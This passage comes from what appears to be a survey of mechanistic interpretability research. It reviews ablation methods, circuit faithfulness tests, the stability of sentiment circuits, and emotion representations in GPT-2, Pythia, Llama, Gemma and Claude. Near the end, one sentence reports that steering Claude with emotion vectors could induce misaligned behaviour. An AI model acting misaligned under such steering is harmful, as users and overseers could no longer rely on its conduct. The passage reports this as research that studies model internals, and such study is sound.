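Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found a similar pattern in Pythia 1B on the two-name task. Ablating the heads that attended most to the right name raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, and ablating the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 33. Ablating both groups lowered accuracy by 53 points, compared with the 26 expected if the effects were additive, and changed the logit difference from +4.00 to −0.47. Xu concludes that the model has redundant pathways for this task.

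Path patching avoids part of the self-repair problem. When the receiver is the final residual stream, it freezes all the other heads, so they can't compensate, though later MLPs still can. The direct effects measured for the four heads from the first round of the movie-review search are therefore fairly safe from self-repair. But a backup head that does little in an ordinary run has little direct effect, so the same search could easily miss it.

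In the second round, the receivers were heads 8.5 and 9.2, and everything after them was recomputed, so heads 10.1, 10.4 and 11.9 could respond to the change. If they compensated for some of it, the figures of 7% and 4% for heads 7.1 and 7.5 are too low, and the route through the second "movie" is more important than it looks. Repeating the round with the later heads frozen would show whether they compensated.

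### The ablation method changes the score

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested the two-name circuit, changing one part of the procedure at a time:

| Change to the test | Effect on measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate the edges outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use values from one other prompt instead of an average | Lower |
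| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the average from more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

With edge ablation at the token positions in the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because this version of the test best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed.

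The result in the last row of the table depends on how the scores are averaged. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Prompts on which the full model's logit difference is near zero can dominate the second calculation, and some outliers in the two-name data were in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without the outliers, scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

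The choice of ablation also helps define the task. Replacing activations with values from another prompt of the same form preserves whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. Zero ablation removes that too, so a circuit has to include more components to pass. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. The circuit needs that edge under zero ablation but not when the replacement values come from another prompt.

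The nine movie-review heads were identified by patching with flipped reviews, so they are proposed to explain only how the model chooses between praise and criticism. A circuit that had to complete the review with the rest of the model set to zero would probably be much larger.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi and colleagues turned the ideal properties of a circuit into three strict tests:

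- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60%).
- **Independence:** when researchers knock out the circuit, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relationship with the full model's.
- **Minimality:** no edge should matter as little as the edges of a random path added to the circuit.

They applied these tests to two circuits compiled from known programs and four that researchers had found in trained transformers:

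| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Two names, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test is very strict, since a circuit that scores 1% below the model on every prompt fails it. A pass on either of the first two tests can also be misleading, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often these tests miss a real difference.

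In tests of minimality, removing about half of the edges from the year circuit, or about 20% from the two-name circuit, did not change the circuit's faithfulness. Careful manual searches had evidently left many unnecessary connections in both circuits.

The circuits did much better when compared with random circuits. Both GPT-2 small circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

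Knocking out a circuit is a poor test by itself. When the replacement values came from a matched prompt, knocking out the entire model did less damage on the two-name and year tasks than knocking out only the circuit. This may be because a full replacement reproduces an ordinary run on the matched prompt, while a partial one mixes two runs. The same result did not occur with zero ablation. The 97% flip rate on the movie reviews comes from a similar test, so it needs a comparison. Patching nine random heads from the same layers, at the same two words, would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen heads.

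### The MIB benchmark

A circuit's faithfulness depends partly on how many edges researchers let it have. Mueller and colleagues therefore score methods over a range of sizes. If $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds with a proportion $k$ of the model's edges, their two measures are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

In practice, the integrals are estimated from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100%. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher when circuits do the task well. CMD (circuit-model distance) is zero when the circuit matches the model at every size, so a circuit that outperforms the model is also counted as wrong.

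They also trained a model to implement a known circuit for the two-name task and checked whether each method could identify its edges. In the last column, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing:

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Finding known edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
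| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Exact patching measures each edge's effect without approximation, yet it was the best method only on GPT-2 small and one of the worst elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because the effect of ablating one edge may not predict the effect of ablating many together. The sentiment circuits also came from exact patching, so the heads with the largest separate effects may not form the best group.

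Circuits made of whole components did badly because adding a component also adds all its outgoing edges. Any circuit defined as a list of heads has this disadvantage, including both sentiment circuits.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that the CMD measure penalizes methods that correctly find components working against the right answer. These components, which include the negative name movers, have large effects, so such a method adds them early, which lowers the circuit's faithfulness and worsens its score. No task in the MIB benchmark involves sentiment.

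### Different samples give different circuits

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate based on a sample of prompts and ask how much it would change with a different sample. They computed exact edge effects in GPT-2 small for individual prompts and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When they approximated the effects with edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added noise to effects that already varied.

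They then repeated the whole search, using integrated gradients, on 100 resampled datasets. To compare two circuits with edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$, they used the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

The table gives averages over GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model disagree.

| What changed | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
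|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from one dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a minimum index of 0.8 under resampling for calling a circuit stable, which would mean sharing about 89% of edges. Resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than drawing a new one did, which is odd because resampling is supposed to imitate new draws. The last row isn't fully comparable because it leaves out the subject-verb task.

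Changing the search settings had even larger effects. On the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the same method gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges. Their Jaccard index of 0.086 suggests they shared only three edges. Both circuits disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts. On the two-name task, the circuits from all seven versions disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so unstable results on that task are weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce the model's behaviour.

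The sentiment researchers avoided the noise from gradients, but their results still depended on which prompts they sampled. Suppose a head has a true average effect of 5%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. With 16 independent prompts, the number they used for some mood-story experiments, the standard error would be about 0.6 percentage points. A head with a true effect between roughly 4% and 6% could then fall on either side of a 5% threshold by chance, while a head with an effect of 15% would be very unlikely to fall below it. Weak heads are therefore the most likely to enter or leave a circuit when the prompts are resampled, including those added to the movie-review circuit only after the researchers lowered the threshold.

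### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits with different edges may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task in which a model sees "A B C D" earlier in the text and has to continue a later "A B C" with "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control, and ran the automated search ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

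The circuits were less specialized than they looked. Each band had its own edges, and circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger, but the edges found only for one band also improved performance on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Even within one band, repeated searches found different edges with the same function.

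A test that finds no difference may be unable to detect one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same analysis detected the difference. This makes the negative result on copying much more convincing.

They also found that a lenient test can hide a circuit's faults. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit than when they kept only the selected edges. Running the nine movie-review heads with all their connections intact would be a similarly lenient test. A high score would support the list of heads, but not the route from 7.1 through "movie" to 8.5, which is a claim about edges.

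### Training, size and other models

The heads that perform a function can change even within one model as it trains. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed four tasks through training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences, 5.9, lost that function near the end of training, just as 11.0 became better at it. Performance stayed stable throughout. The researchers think self-repair may have helped maintain it but left the question open.

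The steps of the two-name algorithm were more durable than the heads. For each step, the researchers divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating everything that could feed into that step. The ratios were generally above 50% at all tested checkpoints after the circuit formed, and above 70% for the final step. The same held, with some differences, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For example, the smallest did not use duplicate-token heads.

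Pythia-2.8b is also the model used in the mood-story work, so this gives some support to the idea that it reads attitudes from commas. It gives less support to the claim that head 12.17 is the most important comma reader, which may be true only at the end of training. No one has followed the mood-story circuit across checkpoints, and Tigges, Hanna and colleagues warn that more complex tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

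Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes several ways in which two models can have the same circuit. Their heads may have the same function, develop at the same time, occupy similar layers or connect to other heads in the same way. Trott compared four small Pythia models, each trained nine times with different random seeds (numbers that fix chance elements of training, such as the starting weights). Heads that attend to the previous token appeared at about the same time, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions in the model varied more. Anyone replicating the movie-review circuit in another model should therefore look for summary writers and readers by function, rather than expect them at 7.1 and 8.5.

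Xu's results suggest that even the types of head may differ between model families. Xu chose heads by where they attended, ablated each group, and recorded the change in accuracy on the two-name task, in percentage points:

| Group of heads | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Attend to the right name (name movers) | +7 | −17 | −18 |
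| Attend to the repeated name (S-inhibition) | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group of heads had the main effect in each model. Some heads with the expected attention pattern made no useful contribution, and ablating others improved the answers. Xu therefore distinguishes causes from correlates and "interferers". The size of an effect also depends on the measure used. Ablating the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE hardly changed accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

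The Pythia 1B column seems to contradict the finding that name movers remain important throughout the Pythia family, but the two studies chose heads differently. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues kept only heads whose ablation lowered the logit difference, and measured their effects with path patching. Xu selected heads by attention and did not hold the rest of the model fixed, so later components could have compensated. Xu's baseline also calls for some caution, because GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts, compared with 99.3% for Wang and colleagues.

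The sentiment search is less vulnerable to this problem than a search by attention alone, because the researchers ranked heads by their effect before looking at where they attend. But they used attention to choose the next receivers and assign roles. The evidence that head 10.4 affects the answer is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does so by reading sentiment from the adjective.

The model may also use different heads when the wording changes. In an informal experiment on GPT-2 small, ablating five heads reversed the model's average pronoun preference when names like "Alice" implied a person's gender, but not when the prompt stated it ("Alex, who is female"). This is weak evidence, because the experiment used only 20 prompts of each kind and the initial preference was very small. A similar experiment on mood would compare "Jack loves parties" with "Jack, who is excited about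 parties".

### The sentiment claims and the case for partial circuits

The claims most open to doubt are about exactly which heads belong to the circuit and how much of the task they account for. Nobody has shown that a new sample of reviews would give the same nine heads, that all nine are necessary, or that they could do the task with the rest of the model ablated.

The claim that sentiment passes through otherwise neutral tokens has broader support. Path patching between heads and a separate sweep over layers and positions both identify the second "movie" as such a token. The evidence for punctuation comes from path patching in Pythia-2.8b, the frozen-attention experiment in seven models, and the ablation of commas in real film reviews. These experiments share some researchers and prompts, so they are not fully independent, but they don't all depend on one threshold or one way of choosing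 heads.

A partial circuit can be enough to support a claim that a route exists. Researchers need to find some heads that use the route and rule out other explanations for their effect, but they don't need to find every head. The failures in Shi and colleagues' strict tests are compatible with this, and they emphasize that the circuits they tested are "far from being random subnetworks".

This defence doesn't cover claims about what the model lacks. An incomplete circuit is poor evidence that GPT-2 small has no other route from "incredible" to "great", or that MLPs play only a minor part. It also can't support the prediction that disabling the known heads would remove the behaviour, because unknown heads or self-repair could preserve it.

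## Emotion circuits in larger language models

Evidence for a partial circuit is stronger if its heads reappear on another task, or if the same arrangement appears in another model. In the small models, that arrangement consists of a sentiment direction, heads that carry sentiment between tokens, and neutral tokens that store it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 look for parts of this arrangement in models with up to 27 billion parameters, covering up to 171 emotions. Most find a representation of emotion or a list of important components, but establishing a circuit in the strict sense also requires identifying the connections between components and showing that the components together account for much of the behaviour. All of this work is about how models infer and express emotion in text, not whether they feel anything.

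### Familiar heads in GPT-2

*How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2026) studies how a model reverses the sentiment of a text. For example, given "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", the model should continue with "bad" or a similar word. The paper uses GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B, all smaller than Pythia-2.8b, so it tests a new task rather than a larger scale. It measures how much each attention head raises the logit of the new word ("bad") relative to that of the original word ("good").

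Five heads in GPT-2 stood out, and three of them belong to the nine-head movie-review circuit:

| Head | Attends from "is" to | Effect on "bad" relative to "good" | Role in movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | "Negative" | raises it | summary writer |
| 9.7 | "good" | raises it | none |
| 10.7 | "good" | raises it | none |
| 10.1 | "good" | lowers it | direct sentiment reader |
| 10.4 | "good" | lowers it | direct sentiment reader |

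Five heads chosen at random would include three of the nine about 0.2% of the time, or about 2% if all five came from layers 7 to 10. This overlap is the best evidence so far that the movie-review heads matter beyond their original template.

Nguyen and colleagues say that heads 10.1 and 10.4 preserve the original sentiment, but these heads might only copy the word "good". The measure tracks "good", so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. Comparing "great" with "terrible" would help, since a head that only copies "good" shouldn't favour either. Head 10.7 is similarly ambiguous. In the two-name task, it attends to the right name and lowers that name's score. If it does the same to "good", it raises "bad" relative to "good" without representing an opposite.

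The researchers also tried prompts ending in "is not", where the right continuation is "good". The heads' effects mostly reversed, but the measure reversed too:

$$\mathrm{LD}_{\text{is}} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{bad}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{good}), \qquad \mathrm{LD}_{\text{is not}} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{good}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{bad})$$

A head with exactly the same output on both prompts would change sign, so the reversal isn't evidence that these heads respond to "not".

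Nguyen and colleagues used transcoders to trace a route from "Negative" to the answer. A feature for negative words in the first MLP affects head 7.5, which in turn affects the MLPs in layers 8 and 9 at the last token. Head 10.7 adds information about "good". This result comes closest to a circuit in the strict sense because it includes connections. It also includes a role for the MLPs, which the earlier sentiment circuits left out. But the researchers tested it by changing individual heads, which doesn't show that the circuit could do the task alone.

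In the main test, GPT-2 had to rewrite whole film-review sentences with the opposite sentiment. The researchers multiplied what head 7.5 reads from the label by factors of up to 1,024. The share of rewritten sentences with the opposite sentiment rose from under 50% to over 90%, and the amount of editing changed by less than 10%. Amplifying head 13.10 in Pythia-410M gave similar results. Such large factors put a head far outside its normal range, so the experiment shows that head 7.5 can control a sentence's sentiment, but not how much it normally affects it.

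### Where larger models infer emotion

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 6,800 short descriptions of real events. For each description, the model had to choose one of 13 labels, such as guilt, relief or fear. The models got roughly 40% or more right, while human readers get about 50%. The researchers kept only the examples that each model got right.

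They then copied activations at the last token from one description to another with a different emotion, and checked whether the model's label changed to match the first description. They did this for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the whole residual stream, in windows of five consecutive layers. Patching the whole stream worked at any point after the middle of the model, because by then the stream contains the answer. Patching only the attention output is more informative. In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, this worked in layers 9 to 11, and patching the MLPs worked in slightly later layers. All ten models had a similar peak in the middle layers.

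Consistent with the other results, disabling attention after layer 10 of the Llama model hardly affected its answers about emotion, even when the researchers disabled it at every token. In a control task, where the model had to name the first word of the description, the last layers mattered most. The layers that matter for emotion are therefore not just those that handle this question format.

With this result, the idea that attention brings emotional information to the last token extends to natural descriptions and many more emotions. The depth is also similar, since the mood-story heads that act at the last token are in layers 12 to 22 of 32. But Tak and colleagues located only the layers, not the individual heads. Layers 9 to 11 of the Llama model contain 96 heads, and the results don't show which of them matter or where they get their input, so the experiments identify a region rather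 than a circuit.

The study provides little evidence about storage at neutral tokens. Tak and colleagues examined only the last five tokens of the prompt, which excluded commas in the middle of a description, and found a clear peak only at the final token. They also changed one position at a time, which could miss information that the model stores in several places.

They also looked for directions that correspond to appraisals, which are judgements about a situation that psychologists link to particular emotions, such as how pleasant an event is and whether someone else caused it. Adding the pleasantness direction at layer 9 made the model answer "joy" and "pride" more often. When the researchers also pushed against the direction for other people's responsibility, "pride" increased and "joy" disappeared. The same changes had implausible effects in early layers and little effect in late ones.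 So a direction much like sentiment still affects the model's answers, but separating joy from pride takes at least one more direction.

### Emotion without emotion words

In a movie review, an attention head can attend to a word like "incredible", but many emotional texts have no such word. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, argues that earlier studies may have found detectors for emotion words rather than for emotional meaning. This criticism applies only partly to Tak and colleagues, whose descriptions include "A housemate came at me with a knife", which contains no emotion word.

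Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 vignettes that convey eight emotions without naming them. In one, a woman sits at a table set for two, opposite a photo and a small urn. Another 96 texts covered the same topics neutrally. In six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, a linear classifier on the activations separated the emotional texts from the neutral ones perfectly. Telling the eight emotions apart was harder, and the score was 4.6–6.7% lower than on texts with emotion words in the 1-billion-parameter models and 1.1–1.9% lower in the larger ones.

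The perfect separation could partly reflect how one author writes emotional and neutral scenes. Keeman tried to rule this out using neutral stories with matching detail and sentence structure, which the classifier scored 0.04 on average, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes. This is a good control, but it doesn't replace texts by other writers.

The patching result is harder to fit with earlier work. When Keeman copied activations from texts with emotion words into vignettes without them, the model identified the vignette's emotion more accurately, regardless of the source text's emotion. If the patch had carried the source's emotion, a mismatched source should have made the answers worse. Keeman concludes that the patch transferred a general signal that something emotional was happening. In Tak and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, patches at the right layers transferred the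 specific label. Both could be true if a model represents emotional importance separately from the type of emotion, and the two experiments transferred different mixtures of them.

This division resembles the one Tigges and colleagues drew between a direction for emotional charge and one for sentiment. Keeman's study doesn't identify a connected set of heads for either part of the division, so it is evidence for separate representations but not for separate circuits.

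### Why fear is easier to switch off than disgust

In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) used sparse autoencoders to examine whether models represent six emotions in the same way. Sparse autoencoders resemble transcoders, but they break the residual stream into features instead of predicting an MLP's output. The study covered seven Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and used 9,870 texts in which people described their own emotions.

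For each emotion, they set one feature at a time to zero at the last token and measured the change in that emotion's logit. They then kept the smallest group of features that produced most of the effect. This left about 251 features per model, or 3.3 per layer for each emotion. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the earliest groups changed fewer than 20% of correct answers, and removing groups in the last layers changed up to about 80%.

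Fear depended on a few strong features, and removing them changed more answers than removing the features for any other emotion. Disgust depended on a larger number of weaker features. Disgust and anger shared more features than any other pair of emotions, although the average Jaccard index was only 0.12. Their features also tended to be active on the same texts, with a correlation of 0.48. This could explain why models mistake disgust for anger.

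The late-layer figures call for some caution because the model is about to write the emotion's name. A last-layer feature that raises the logit of "fear" may represent that word rather than the emotion in the text. Shu and colleagues have causal evidence that these features affect the answer, but unlike a circuit analysis, their work doesn't trace how information gets from the text to the features.

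These results still complicate the idea of a single sentiment direction. Fear, anger and disgust are all negative, so a model needs features beyond a single sentiment score to distinguish them. Disgust itself may not be a single category, since in some models its features separated into physical revulsion and disapproval of someone's behaviour.

### Neurons and heads for expressing emotion

The studies of inference ask a model to name an emotion. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, instead studied how a model writes in an angry or happy style. (This is not the Wang of the two-name task.) They gave Llama-3.2-3B 480 everyday events, described without emotion words, and instructions such as "Always reply in anger". They then subtracted the average activation over six emotions for the same event, which removes most of what the event itself contributes. With $h_{e,g}$ as the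 activation for emotion $e$ and event $g$, the direction for an emotion is roughly

$$v_e \propto \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \left( h_{e,g} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{e'} h_{e',g} \right)$$

where $G$ is the set of events. The researchers ranked neurons by how much they write along this direction, and heads by how far the projection on it falls without them. Their final circuit for each emotion has about 560 components, ten for each attention or MLP stage on average, with more in the stages that affect the final emotion most.

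To test it, they removed the emotion instruction and added the typical activation pattern for the emotion to those components. GPT-4o-mini judged that 99.65% of the replies to new events had the intended emotion, compared with 91.22% when they added a direction to the residual stream and 98.96% when they asked for the emotion. For surprise, the rate was 100%, compared with 67.71% for adding the direction.

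These results show that setting the chosen components to the right values is enough to produce emotional text, but not that the model depends on those components when it follows an ordinary instruction. Researchers could test for this dependence by leaving the instruction in place, disabling the circuit and checking whether the replies become neutral.

Wang and colleagues did disable some components, but they measured the projection on the emotion direction, not the text. For neurons this comes close to being circular, because removing the neurons that write most along a direction has to lower the projection on it. For heads, their results in Qwen2.5-7B give much weaker support. These are the changes in projection, averaged over the six emotions:

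| Removed per layer | Selected heads | Random heads | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −107 | −129 | not tested | not tested |
| 2 | −201 | −171 | −143 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −312 | −210 | −214 | −0.4 |
| 8 | −512 | −323 | −298 | −0.8 |

Removing one random head per layer did more damage than removing the top-ranked one. Removing the selected heads did clearly more damage than removing random ones only when the researchers removed several per layer, and even then random heads had well over half the effect. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from losing heads, regardless of which ones.

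Control over the text was also weaker in Qwen. Adding a direction worked over 92% of the time for happiness and surprise, but less than 5% of the time for each of the four negative emotions. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions. Using the circuit at double strength raised the overall success rate to 66.18%, still well below the rate of about 92% from a plain instruction. The rate was 18% for anger but 100% for disgust, so resistance to negative emotions can't be the whole explanation.

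In Llama, the circuits for different emotions shared many heads (an overlap of 0.454) but few neurons (0.056). Wang and colleagues take this to mean that shared heads move emotional information around and separate neurons give it a particular character. This would fit sentiment circuits in which heads carry the information. However, a layer has far fewer heads than neurons, so heads would overlap more even if chosen at random. The study identifies components and a way to control them, but it doesn't map which heads feed which neurons, so it doesn't establish a circuit in the strict sense.

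### From one direction to a plane

Researchers have also studied how a model arranges many emotions relative to each other. In the main study, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the study's central measurements on Gemma-2-27B, a model without assistant training. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories for the replication, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. The vector for an emotion is the average activation over its stories minus the average over all emotions.

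Principal component analysis of these vectors gave similar results in the two models:

| Measure | Gemma-2-27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Variation along the first component | 26.7% | about 27% |
| Variation along the second component | 13.4% | about 14% |
| Correlation with human ratings of valence | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Correlation with human ratings of arousal | 0.67 | 0.66 |

In psychology, valence means how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal means how intense it is. The valence axis therefore corresponds to the sentiment direction, not to the direction for emotional charge that Tigges and colleagues called valence. The 171 emotions differ most in pleasantness, the same difference that the movie reviews isolate, which is good support for treating sentiment as a basic variable. But the first two components explain only about 40% of the variation in Gemma, so most of the differences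 between emotions lie in other components.

Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because the result held only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included. Valence was more stable, and already correlated with human ratings at 0.48 in the word embeddings, before the first layer. This agrees with GPT-2 small, where positive and negative adjectives are separable from the start.

The depth at which valence appears varies more than these results suggest. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports peak correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. In Gemma, valence was strong in the early layers and collapsed later, while in Apertus it was absent early and emerged in the middle layers. Sentiment patching works best around the middle layers in small models, but this may therefore not hold in all models. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) also finds that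 emotions form a rough circle on the valence and arousal axes, and uses these axes to steer several kinds of behaviour.

Steering along emotion vectors works in small models too. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports changes in the expected direction in all nine models it tested, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama-3.2 with 3 billion. For happiness, the measured change was +16 in base Llama-3.2 and +7,591 in base Gemma-3 1B. Such differences came mostly from anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to point in similar directions, so a larger number doesn't mean a model represents emotion more strongly.

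Hollowell reports that Sofroniew and colleagues also found that steering Claude with emotion vectors could induce misaligned behaviour. This extends the causal evidence for emotion directions from word choice to behaviour. Hollowell's replication covers only the representations, and the findings it describes concern vectors and their effects rather than a circuit of heads that produces or reads them.

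One result in the replication bears on storage. On text outside the stories, at least 52% of the emotion vectors were most active at a token that does not express a concept. Even when a document contained the emotion's name, the vector peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time. Storage at neutral tokens would produce this pattern, but so would unusually large activations at those tokens in general. Hollowell treats the result as a warning against inferring a vector's meaning from the single tokens where it peaks.

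Only an intervention can show whether later heads use the emotion represented at these tokens. The comma experiment on mood stories has been run only on models of up to about 7 billion parameters, and running it on Gemma-2-27B would test this in a larger model.
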